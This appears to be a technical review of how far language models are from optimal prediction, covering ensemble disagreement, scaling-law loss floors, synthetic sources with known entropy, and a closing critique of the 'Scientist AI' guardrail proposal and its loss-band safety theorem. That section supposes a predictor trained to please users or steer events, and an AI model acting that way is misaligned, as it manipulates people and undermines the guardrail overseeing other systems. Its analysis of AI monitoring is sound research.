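They compared 72 ensembles of public models. The cleanest comparisons use models from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families that differ only in their random seed. Others pair different releases, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and the largest pairs two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each. They also trained their own small models, which predict text one byte at a time. They tested all the models on the same 96 passages of web text from August 2026.

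In every family, both the spread and the total excess fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters, but the spread fell more slowly. The table gives the exponents, with the excess calculated from a floor of 0.317 nats per byte.

| Family | Spread exponent | Excess exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.253 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.246 |
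| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.222 and 0.247 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.313 |
| Byte-level models | 0.082 | 0.164 |

A Delphi model ten times as large has 37% less spread and 51% less excess, so the visible share of the excess grows with size. With the same floor, this share rises from 8.9% at 447 million parameters to 12.6% at 9.7 billion.

Disagreement still doesn't reveal most of the excess loss, and a comparison with a stronger model shows this without an estimate of the floor. The three largest Delphi models have an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, and pooling them lowers it to 0.435. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.334 on the same passages, so pooling removed 0.011 nats of excess and left at least 0.102.

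### Why the floor is the main limitation

The spread itself does not depend on the floor, but the visible share does, because it divides the spread by the excess. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set their range for the floor in four steps:

1. They took 28 ensembles from the five public families and fitted a power law to each family's spread.
2. For each candidate floor, they fitted a second power law to each family's invisible excess. They then measured how closely the floor plus the two laws matched the models' losses.
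3. The best match was at 0.317 nats per byte. They kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26% of the best, which gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352.
4. They lowered the top of the range to 0.334, the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model they tested.

A measured loss sets the top of this range, apart from sampling error, but the bottom comes from extrapolating a fitted formula, so it is as uncertain as any other scaling-law floor. The 26% rule comes from a standard 95% test, but the test's assumptions about the errors do not hold here, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat the result as a sensitivity range.

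This is how the visible share changes with the choice of floor for the smallest and largest Delphi models, calculated from their measured losses and corrected spreads.

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | 447 million parameters | 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The visible share grows with model size for every floor in the range, but barely at the low end. With a floor of zero, it shrinks. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between 0.144 and 0.204, all below the range. The finding that the share grows is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the share. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives estimates from 17% to 42% for the Qwen models.

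The disagreement among the largest Delphi models is 0.016 nats per byte. If the floor is within the range, their excess loss is between 0.113 and 0.186 nats per byte, so using the disagreement to estimate it would give a figure 7 to 11 times too low.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the excess in each context separately, using the KL divergence from a stronger reference model. The visible share again grew with size in all five families they tested this way. But the estimate misses errors the members share with the reference. This bias probably grows as the members approach the reference in quality, which would make the visible share appear to rise faster than it does.

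Spread was more useful for finding the contexts with the most excess. For the largest Qwen pair, it explained 54% of the variation between contexts in reference-based excess, while the entropy of a single model's predictions explained 10%. Spread also did better than entropy for the largest models in the other public families, but entropy did better for the small byte-level models at every size.

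### Ensembles that share most of their training

Training several large models from scratch costs a lot, so people often train one model most of the way and then branch it into several copies. Each copy sees the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models and found that the spread lost, compared with independent models, follows roughly a square-root law:

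share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445

Branching copies of a model halfway through training reduces the spread between them by about 63%. Extending the law to copies that separate for only the last tenth of training gives a reduction of about 82%. If the same law held for the largest Delphi models, an ensemble of such late branches would reveal only about 2% of their excess loss, instead of 12.6%.

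Adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the rest of the network stays fixed, reduce the spread even further. They are a popular way to build ensembles of language models with little compute. Pairs of adapters had between a quarter and a half of the spread of ordinary late branches from the same checkpoint. Close agreement within such an ensemble mostly reflects its members' shared training.

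Rewarding a branch for disagreeing does not solve the problem. In a test on four sizes of byte-level model, such a reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the increase in spread, so the pool's loss hardly changed. The added disagreement came mostly from new mistakes and revealed very little of the excess loss that was already there.

### Why larger models disagree less

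Models that are all close to the true distribution must also be close to each other, so shrinking disagreement may mean that the models are approaching that distribution. Kirsch's experiments show that disagreement can also shrink for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

Suppose half the networks in a large collection predict 90% and the other half predict 50%. If we divide them at random into large groups and treat each group's average as one model's prediction, every group predicts about 70%. The groups then agree almost perfectly, although the networks within them disagree as much as before. Total disagreement is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them, and here nearly all of it is within them.

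Kirsch tested this by putting 24 networks, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, into groups of one to twelve. As the groups got larger, the disagreement between them fell towards zero on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never trained on. In a simpler test, networks learned a curve from only four points, and the disagreement between groups vanished even between the points, where the networks had no data.

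Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over many units that would give different answers on their own. Ensembles of wider networks trained on handwritten digits did disagree less than ensembles of narrower ones, with about the same accuracy. They also disagreed less about pictures of clothing, for which no digit is a correct answer. The hypothesis has theoretical support, because in the limit of infinite width, under certain conditions, networks with different random starting points all converge to the same function. Their disagreement would be zero even if that function were wrong.

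However, in the digit experiment, disagreement did not become less useful for comparing inputs as it shrank. The wider ensembles told clothing from digits slightly better, even though the gap between their average scores on the two had narrowed.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement. From one wide network trained on digits, he extracted ten smaller ones by switching off different sets of weights, chosen to keep the training loss low but differ as much as possible. The ten disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. This fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch notes, does not prove it. The amount of disagreement recovered depends on how strongly the procedure favors differences between the smaller networks, so it is no more reliable as an estimate of excess loss than disagreement within an ordinary ensemble.

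## How close do sequence models come when the optimum is known?

Researchers who write the program that generates the data can calculate the irreducible loss and measure a model's excess loss directly. Unlike the uniform random tokens in the memorisation experiment, whose irreducible loss was also known, the sources in this section have structure that a model can fail to learn.

### Two sources with a known floor

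A simple chain produces zeros and ones. Each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 90% and flips with probability 10%. Once we know the previous symbol, nothing earlier helps, so the entropy rate is

0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits per symbol

Zeros and ones are equally common, so a model that ignores their order has a loss of 1 bit per symbol, of which 0.531 is excess. A model that uses the previous symbol but estimates the flip rate as 12% has a loss of 0.472 bits per symbol, of which 0.003 is excess.

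The simplest way to learn such a chain is to count how often each symbol follows each other symbol. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) derives the expected excess loss of this method. After D symbols, each free probability adds about 1/(2D) nats. The chain has two free probabilities, one flip rate for each symbol, so counting 1,000 symbols leaves an excess of about 0.001 nats.

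In a hidden Markov source, the predictor never sees the state that determines the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 90% or moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then outputs the new state's letter with probability 85% or each of the other letters with probability 7.5%.

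The optimal predictor keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it in two steps:

1. Allow for the move. A state with belief b has probability 0.05 + 0.85b after the source moves.
2. Use the letter. Multiply each state's probability by its chance of producing the observed letter, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the source outputs A, A and then B. The table gives percentages for A, B and C in that order.

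| Letters so far | Belief over states | Prediction for the next letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| A | 85, 7.5, 7.5 | 67, 16, 16 |
| A, A | 97.5, 1.3, 1.3 | 76, 12, 12 |
| A, A, B | 54, 42, 4 | 47, 39, 14 |

Allowing for a possible change of state before the third letter lowers the probability of state A from 97.5% to 87.8% and raises that of state B to 6.1%. The third letter, B, is much more likely to come from state B, but state A was so probable beforehand that it remains the most likely state. A predictor that used only the last letter would give a 67% probability that the next letter is B, and its excess loss in this context would be 0.26 nats.

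There is no simple formula for the entropy rate of Mess3, but we can bound it on both sides. The best predictor that sees only the last three letters has an expected loss of 0.798 nats, so the entropy rate is no higher than that. The best predictor that sees the last two letters and the hidden state just before them has an expected loss of 0.787 nats. Knowing that state is at least as useful as knowing all the earlier letters, so the entropy rate is at least 0.787 nats. We can't calculate this kind of lower bound for natural text because we don't know the hidden state. For a more exact figure, Grassberger (2024), in *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield*, recommends the forward algorithm, which is the belief update above. Averaging its log loss over a long simulated sequence gives the entropy rate.

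### Markov chains

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks. The tokens are the nodes of a random network, and each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. The entropy of each step is the logarithm of the current node's number of neighbours. In one network with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, this averages about 2.6 nats over a walk. A predictor that estimated the transition probabilities by counting would have a loss about 0.005 nats above that average after ten million steps.

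The transformers learned more slowly than counting. The part of their excess that more data could remove shrank roughly as D^−0.75, while the excess from counting shrinks as 1/D. Barkeshli and colleagues also built a source from the frequencies of 33 million token pairs in web text, and on that source the same part shrank as about D^−0.55. Ten times as much data would remove 90% of the excess from counting, but only 82% of this part of the transformers' excess at the first exponent and 72% at the second. The comparison slightly favors counting, because the fact that only the last token matters is built into it.

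A harder task uses a new chain for every sequence, so the model has to infer the probabilities from the sequence. The optimal forecast is then the posterior predictive. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), under a common choice of prior, this means adding a constant to every count. If all flip rates are equally likely beforehand, the constant is 1. Suppose a zero has been followed by another zero eight times and by a one once. The optimal forecast for a one after the next zero is then (1 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 18%. If the true rate is 10%, the expected loss of this forecast is 0.026 nats higher than that of a forecast made knowing the rate, even though it is optimal given the sequence.

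In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) followed transformers as they learned this task. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) describes their final performance as close to Bayes-optimal.

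The middle phase could mislead anyone who estimates the floor from a loss curve. On the flipping chain, a model that used only single-symbol frequencies would have a loss of about 1 bit, more than twice the entropy rate. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution may delay the better one, so the loss could stay nearly flat for a while well above the floor.

### Automata

A probabilistic finite automaton also has states, but each symbol it outputs determines the next state. A predictor that is given the automaton can therefore always compute its current state from the symbols so far. The entropy of a whole string is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to the state times the entropy of the next symbol there.

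In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They sampled 20,000 strings from each and trained small recurrent networks and transformers on them, about 15,000 models of each kind. On average, loss exceeded the optimum by 8.7 bits per string for the recurrent networks and 13.5 for the transformers. Every automaton's mean string length was at most 46 symbols, so these figures amount to at least 0.19 and 0.29 bits per symbol.

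These gaps are surprisingly large for such simple sources. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain them. The largest automata have 256 free probabilities, and if their strings average 20 symbols, estimating those probabilities by counting, with the states known, would leave an excess loss of about 0.0003 nats per symbol. But the networks had to discover the states, and they trained for only two passes through the data, with settings that Borenstein and colleagues lacked the resources to tune for each automaton.

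Part of the gap may also come from the test data. Borenstein and colleagues excluded any string that appeared in the training data, which can leave too many rare strings. Suppose half of an automaton's strings are the single letter "a" and the rest are spread evenly over a million long strings. The entropy is 11.0 bits. If every copy of "a" went into the training data, a perfect model would have a loss of 20.9 bits per test string, an apparent excess of 10 bits.

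The comparisons between automata are more informative than the averages. One of the strongest predictors of the gap was the automaton's *rank*, which measures how many independent patterns its next-symbol probabilities contain. A network turns its last hidden layer into log probabilities with a single linear map, so a network with 8 hidden dimensions can't exactly match an automaton of rank 12. Expected string length also mattered, especially for transformers, but this is partly because the measure sums the excess over a string's symbols. Automata with higher entropy had smaller gaps. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that structure is what makes a source hard to learn, so a truly random one is trivial to imitate.

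Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, studied where that structure lies. Their *m-local entropy* measures how uncertain the next symbol remains when a predictor sees only the few symbols before it. Languages with higher local entropy were harder for both transformers and recurrent networks to learn. Local entropy can differ from the entropy rate. For example, a source might repeatedly output two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Its entropy rate is two thirds of a bit per symbol, but a predictor that sees only the previous bit has a loss of one bit per symbol.

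### Grammars

A context-free grammar builds strings by replacing symbols with sequences of other symbols, so phrases can contain other phrases. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-style transformers on strings from artificial grammars of this kind. The models often produced strings that followed the rules, but a model can produce only valid strings and still have excess loss if it gives them the wrong probabilities. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also estimated the KL divergence per symbol from 20,000 samples, and found that the models' probabilities for whole strings closely matched the true ones.

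*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) shows how errors add up when a grammar refers to itself. If each use of a rule leads to an average of R further uses, the rule is used 1/(1 − R) times in total, so the total error is twice that of a single use at R = 0.5 and ten times at R = 0.9. The strings also get longer, so the error per symbol need not grow. In one experiment, a small transformer handled longer prefixes well but failed on very deeply nested ones. These are so rare under the grammar that the failure hardly affects the average loss.

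### Beliefs inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on Mess3 tracks the belief over hidden states. The network had four layers of width 64 and took ten letters as input. For each possible input, the researchers calculated the optimal belief and used linear regression to predict it from the network's activations. The predictions were accurate, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, and improved during training as the network's loss approached the optimum.

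They repeated this with the source that outputs two random bits and a third determined by them. An optimal predictor of this source has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The network still represented them differently. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-bit probabilities explained only 31%. The distinctions are useful because beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next bit can give different ones for later bits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks also represent beliefs in this linear form.

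This is good evidence about what the networks compute. But accurate beliefs can be recovered with a linear map even from a network that uses them poorly, so only the loss shows how close the predictions are to optimal.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) studies models in "Bayesian wind tunnels", controlled tests in which the optimal prediction is known at every position. Every training sequence comes from a new random task, so memorising earlier tasks is useless.

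In the first test, a sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Once 16 pairs are known, the best prediction for a new input gives equal probability to each of the four unused outputs, which is an entropy of 2 bits. After a transformer with 2.67 million parameters was trained on 9.6 million sequences, the entropy of its predictions differed from the optimal entropy by an average of 0.003 bits.

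The second test uses hidden Markov sources with five states and five symbols. Each sequence starts with a description of its source, so the model only has to track the probabilities of the hidden states. After training on 6.4 million sequences, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits. Agarwal and colleagues used a transformer of almost the same size to compare designs, and its error was 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. A network of this size can therefore reach the smaller error with careful training, but we can't assume that such networks usually do.

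A small entropy error also doesn't guarantee a small excess loss. If the optimal forecast is 30% and a model predicts 70%, the entropies are equal but the excess loss is 0.339 nats. To rule out such mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For the hidden Markov test, they report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) of 0.018. These figures can't both be right, because a distance of 0.018 requires a divergence of at least 0.0006 nats. Even a divergence of 0.0006 nats would be very close to optimal.

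*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) extends the method to tasks where the model must also infer which kind of rule produced the sequence. In the successful cases, the entropy error fell to between 0.009 and 0.12 bits.

### Longer sequences

Agarwal and colleagues trained models on hidden Markov sequences with 20 predictions and then tested them on longer ones. Besides a full transformer, they trained one without attention in its top two layers and a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens. The table gives average entropy errors in bits.

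| Network | 20 predictions | 30 predictions | 50 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.409 | not given | 0.402 |

On sequences of the trained length, the second network looks almost optimal, but on longer sequences with 50 predictions, it is much worse than the multilayer perceptron, which never learned to track the belief. The rule for updating the belief is the same at position 45 as at position 15, so a network that had learned the rule should not have failed on longer sequences. The full transformer did far better, but its error still grew almost 400-fold.

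Nothing in the 20-step results would have warned a researcher about the second network.

### Regression and images

In another wind tunnel, the model sees six noisy examples of a random linear function of three variables and predicts the output for a seventh input. The optimal prediction averages over all linear functions that could have produced the examples. A transformer with 857,000 parameters, trained on 3.2 million sequences, had a KL divergence of 0.034 nats from this optimum, compared with 0.22 nats for a multilayer perceptron of matched size.

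Someone who knew the function would do better than the optimal predictor, which has to infer it from six examples. By a rough calculation, the remaining uncertainty about the function adds about 0.3 nats to the optimal predictor's loss. A researcher who treated the noise alone as the irreducible loss would therefore estimate the transformer's excess loss at about ten times its actual value.

The optimum also depends on the prior. If the training sequences had used only a thousand functions, the best predictor would consider only those thousand. It could beat the general method on new sequences from those functions but fail badly on a function outside that set.

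*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen and Wang, 2021) uses *normalizing flows*, networks that turn random noise into images by a reversible transformation, to create image datasets with a known Bayes error. Each noise vector corresponds to exactly one image, so any classifier of the images can be converted into a classifier of the noise that makes the same mistakes, and vice versa. The Bayes error is therefore the same for both, and it can be calculated for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. For example, if two classes are Gaussians centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the Bayes error is 15.9%. Doubling the standard deviation raises it to 30.9%. By adjusting the spread, Theisen and Wang made datasets that resemble standard benchmarks but have almost any Bayes error they choose. Some, but not all, modern classifiers came very near the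 optimal accuracy.

### Where the gaps remain

When a process has long memory, any predictor with a short context falls short of the optimum, but the gap is bounded if the number of hidden states is finite. The future depends on the past only through the current state, so with n states the past contains at most log n of information about the future. Define the gap at length m as the excess loss of the best predictor that sees only the last m symbols. The gaps over all m sum to at most log n and never grow as m increases, so the gap at length m is at most (log n)/m. For 16 states and 100 symbols, this bound is 0.04 bits.

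*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that for some hidden Markov sources, no short-memory predictor can do much better than this bound. It also shows that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, every algorithm needs a great deal of time or data to reach a small excess loss on some sources. The bound is uninformative for the Santa Fe process, because its endless list of facts amounts to an unlimited number of states.

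*Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning* (2023) tested predictors on large, randomly generated sources with known minimum error. Most of these sources had unlimited memory, and a type of predictor that uses a fixed window of recent symbols had an error above the minimum no matter how it chose its output.

A network can also be too narrow to reach the minimum loss. Shai and colleagues suggest that a transformer needs at least as many dimensions as the smallest hidden Markov model of the source has states. Mess3 needs only three dimensions, but a board game or natural language would need far more than any network has.

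Limited depth is harder to notice. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on text generated by other transformers. The results were nearly identical whether the source transformer had two layers or four. The researchers suspect that a two-layer network can't distinguish the two kinds of text. If so, its loss would level off smoothly on the four-layer text, and the curve would not show that a deeper network could do better.

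Each rare symbol adds little to the average loss, but there are many of them. The web text used to build the token-pair source contained about 130 million different pairs. To keep the experiment manageable, Barkeshli and colleagues removed every pair that appeared five times or fewer, which left 33 million. The source therefore lacked about three quarters of the original pairs, the ones that would have been hardest to learn.

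### Do floor estimators recover a known entropy?

None of these experiments checks a scaling-law floor or an ensemble's estimate of the excess against the exact value. Barkeshli and colleagues come closest. They fitted a constant plus a power law to the losses on each source and took the smallest fitted constant as a rough estimate of that source's entropy. The estimates were 5.40 nats per token for the token-pair source, 4.04 for text from a one-layer transformer, 3.81 for text from a two-layer one and 3.18 for real web text. The order is plausible, but they did not compare the 5.40 with the token-pair source's exact entropy, which can be calculated from its table of frequencies.

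The entropy of the transformer-generated text can be estimated, although they consider it infeasible to compute because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with sequence length. That growth would apply to a method that had to estimate every sequence's probability from counts, but here the source is a model that assigns a probability to each token it generates. The average of minus the log of those probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the entropy, and a few million generated tokens should be enough to put it within about 0.01 nats.

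Researchers could test these estimators with few resources by generating text from one language model, training others of various sizes on it, and comparing the loss floor fitted by a scaling law with the source model's measured entropy. They could also check how much of the trained models' true excess loss appears as disagreement between them. The test would still favour scaling laws, because transformers can certainly represent a source that is a transformer, while nobody knows how well they can represent the source of human text. An estimator that failed the test would deserve little trust on real text, and even one that passed might not work there.

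The partial evidence from earlier sections is discouraging. Scaling fits gave positive constants for mathematics problems even though the answers had zero entropy, and variation among eight networks greatly understated their error on images with repeated labels. Barkeshli and colleagues also report that nearly all their fitted constants were sensitive to the range of models and data used in the fit, and their confidence intervals don't account for this sensitivity.

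### What carries over to natural data

The good results show that transformers can learn some kinds of inference almost perfectly. So if a language model's loss is far above the optimum, the reason is probably not that it can't update beliefs about a few hidden states.

These results are weak evidence that any language model is near-optimal on text, because the conditions made learning much easier. Two numbers specify Mess3, and the transformer that learned it trained on millions of sequences. The wind tunnels supplied unlimited new sequences from the same distribution as the test. Text has far more structure relative to the amount of data available, and much of that structure is rare or spread over long distances.

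Failures probably carry over better, especially those caused by long memory. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* argues that a model can use a word n tokens back only if the correlation at that distance exceeds the sampling noise. That noise shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of training text, so a correlation half as strong takes four times as much text to detect. In this theory, most of the excess loss comes from context too far back for the model to use. The theory predicted how fast loss fell with more data on a set of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, with no constants adjusted to fit those loss curves.

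The measured conditional entropy also approached its limit slowly as the context length n grew, with the gap shrinking roughly as n^−0.33 for the stories and n^−0.27 for Wikipedia. If those rates continued, doubling the context length a model can use would remove only about 20% of the remaining gap for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia.

A natural test set can also include data from known sources. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test are dice rolls, shuffled lists or outputs of a simple chain, and the model's loss on each is 0.5 bits above the minimum. Those tokens add 0.005 bits to its average excess loss, whatever the minimum for the other 99%. Like a comparison with a stronger model, this gives only a lower bound on the excess, but it can catch errors that every available model shares.

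## Can a safety argument rest on a predictor being near-optimal?

Tests on known sources can show that a predictor is far from optimal, but a safety argument needs an upper limit on its distance from optimal. One AI safety proposal depends directly on that distance. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems with goals of their own are dangerous and propose instead building a "Scientist AI", which would explain data and answer questions with probabilities.

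The Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an action proposed by another AI system would cause harm. The action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough. This works only if the estimates are honest, so the proposal relies on a training objective with a single optimal solution, which the predictor should approach more closely as it gets more computing power. A predictor close to that solution could distort its answers only slightly.

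### What the predictor is supposed to match

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the argument. It starts with a prior over possible explanations of the world and a fixed set of data, which together determine a posterior and therefore one correct probability for each question. That probability is the optimal prediction from limited data, so it can still be wrong about the world.

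Most of the training data would record only that a source made a claim, not whether the claim is true. A web page from the Flat Earth Society would be evidence of what the society says, not of the shape of the Earth. Training must also never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Otherwise it might learn to please its users, or to steer events to make them easier to predict.

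The 2026 paper requires a training objective J that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. It does not give a formula for J.

### Loss bands

Real training stops before J reaches zero, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They choose a harmful event and put the predictor behind a guardrail that uses its own estimates of harm. The predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would still raise the log-odds of the event (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by more than a set limit, compared with releasing nothing. They then divide the range of J into bands of equal width and argue as follows:

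1. Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors in each band is dangerous. Call the largest of these fractions R.
2. Assume that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band by more than C.
3. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction in every band is then at most C × R. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it has the same limit.

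If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1 and the theorem is useless.

The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. For a harm that a single wrong answer could cause, the fraction is 1%.

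An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per query and, in the simplest case, assumes every direction is equally likely. Suppose 10,000 of a billion queries matter for the harm. On average, they account for 0.001% of the total squared error. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for even 1% of it is below 10^−12,000,000.

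These numbers are much too optimistic for neural networks, because their mistakes are not independent. A network handles new questions by answering them as it answers similar ones, so if it rates one kind of manipulative message as harmless, it will probably do so for thousands of users. If one predictor in a million has such a flaw, and the flaw causes all 10,000 mistakes, R is at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not assume independence, and that the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many predictors in the band share.

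### What the argument assumes

The proof derives the limit from C and R but does not establish their values. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is not too large, because nothing in training directly favours harmful predictors. They offer structural reasons for a small R but have not shown that R is small for any specific harm.

The paper suggests searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The low-loss bands where trained predictors end up are especially hard to check, because randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss and ordinary sampling would therefore produce hardly any examples. The paper suggests that methods from statistical physics might help.

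The argument also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment, which does not follow from each answer being safe. If each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add up, a thousand answers raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

The paper leaves the error caused by limited computing power to future work. It also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, even when they come from too little data or computation.

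### Can anyone tell which band a predictor is in?

The theorem doesn't depend on the predictor's distance from the posterior, because R is the largest fraction in any band, but other parts of the safety case do. For readers who doubt the assumption about C, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument that with enough computation the predictor approaches the posterior, so its guardrail becomes as safe as the posterior's. This gives no assurance about a particular predictor unless someone knows how close it is to the posterior.

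The safety margin also depends on how far the predictor is from optimal. Suppose a guardrail must block every action with at least a 1% chance of harm under the posterior. If the predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail can safely allow actions that the predictor rates below 0.6%. If the error could be a full percentage point, the guardrail can't safely allow anything. Errors this small are hard to detect from the loss, because a predictor that gives 0.6% when the posterior probability is 1% has an excess loss of only 0.0011 nats on that question.

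Estimates of excess log loss are far less precise than that. The best open model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, has a loss of 0.3337 nats per byte on recent web text. They estimated a range for the floor from a scaling-law fit capped at this same loss, which gives the following values for the model's excess.

| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Excess per byte | Share of the loss | Excess over 1,000 bytes |
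|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2602 (bottom of the range) | 0.0735 | 22% | 73.5 nats |
| 0.3173 (best fit) | 0.0165 | 4.9% | 16.5 nats |
| 0.3337 (top of the range) | 0 | 0% | 0 |

An excess of 73.5 nats would mean the true distribution typically gives a 1,000-byte passage about 10³² times the probability that the model gives it. If loss bands were 0.01 nats per byte wide, the model could be in any of eight.

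This range reflects the assumptions behind the fit and is not a confidence interval. The zero in the last row appears only because the model's own loss is the cap, so it is not evidence that the model is optimal.

Models tested on the same text have the same irreducible loss, so researchers can still tell when two of them are about equally close to optimal, but not how close they are.

Log loss also has the wrong optimum for this purpose, because the true distribution minimizes it, while the Scientist AI is supposed to match the posterior, which generally has some excess loss. And many of the questions the Scientist AI would have to answer, such as what somebody intended, never have an observed outcome to score.

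### Objectives with a known zero

The average KL divergence from the posterior to the predictor would meet the paper's requirement for J, since it is zero only when the two agree. But calculating it requires the posterior, which the predictor is meant to approximate. Researchers can tell how close a predictor is to optimal only if they know the objective's minimum and can calculate its value for that predictor.

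*Generative flow networks* have objectives of this kind. They build an object, such as a scientific theory, in steps, and are trained to produce each object x with probability proportional to a given positive score R(x). If the score is the theory's prior probability times the probability it gives the data, the target distribution is the posterior. Training doesn't require calculating the sum of all the scores, which is usually the hard part of Bayesian inference.

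The method treats probability as a flow that starts at one point and divides among the possible objects. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) calls a network balanced when the flow into every finished object equals its score. The total flow is then the sum of the scores, and each object's probability is its share of that sum. For a step from state s to state s′, *Trajectory balance* (2022) gives this loss:

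( ln [F(s) × P(s′ given s)] / [F(s′) × B(s given s′)] )²

F is the estimated flow through a state, P is the probability of taking the step, and B is the probability that a path through s′ came from s. The loss is zero when the two descriptions of the flow match.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be any of three kinds, which land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. One toss comes up heads. Each kind's score is a third of its chance of heads, so the scores are 0.083, 0.167 and 0.250. The network chooses a kind in a single step and can reach each kind in only one way, so B is 1 and the loss compares the flow into each kind with its score. The table shows a partly trained network with a total flow of 0.5.

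| Coin | Score | Network's probability | Flow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% heads | 0.083 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 50% heads | 0.167 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 75% heads | 0.250 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.050 |

The losses are not zero, so the network has not reached the posterior. We can see this without computing the correct probabilities, which are 16.7%, 33.3% and 50%. Log loss would be much less informative. The network's expected log loss on the next toss, averaged over the posterior, is 0.681 nats, but we can't tell from that number that the posterior's own prediction would have a loss of 0.679.

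The balance losses also put an upper limit on the network's distance from the optimum. If the logarithm in the formula is between −ε and ε for every coin, the KL divergence from the posterior to the network's distribution is at most 2ε. Here ε is 0.223, so the divergence is at most 0.45 nats. The actual divergence is 0.020 nats, so the limit is loose.

### What a zero does not cover

The limit holds only if someone checks every coin. Suppose the total flow is 0.25 and the network gives the first two coins probabilities of almost one third and two thirds, leaving almost nothing for the third. The flows into the first two coins match their scores, so their losses are almost zero, but the network has missed the third coin, which should have half the probability. Testing the network on its own samples would not reveal the mistake, because it almost never picks that coin. The guarantee in *Trajectory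 balance* therefore requires a training procedure that gives every possible path some chance of being sampled. If there are vastly many possible theories, even such a procedure would leave most of them unsampled in practice.

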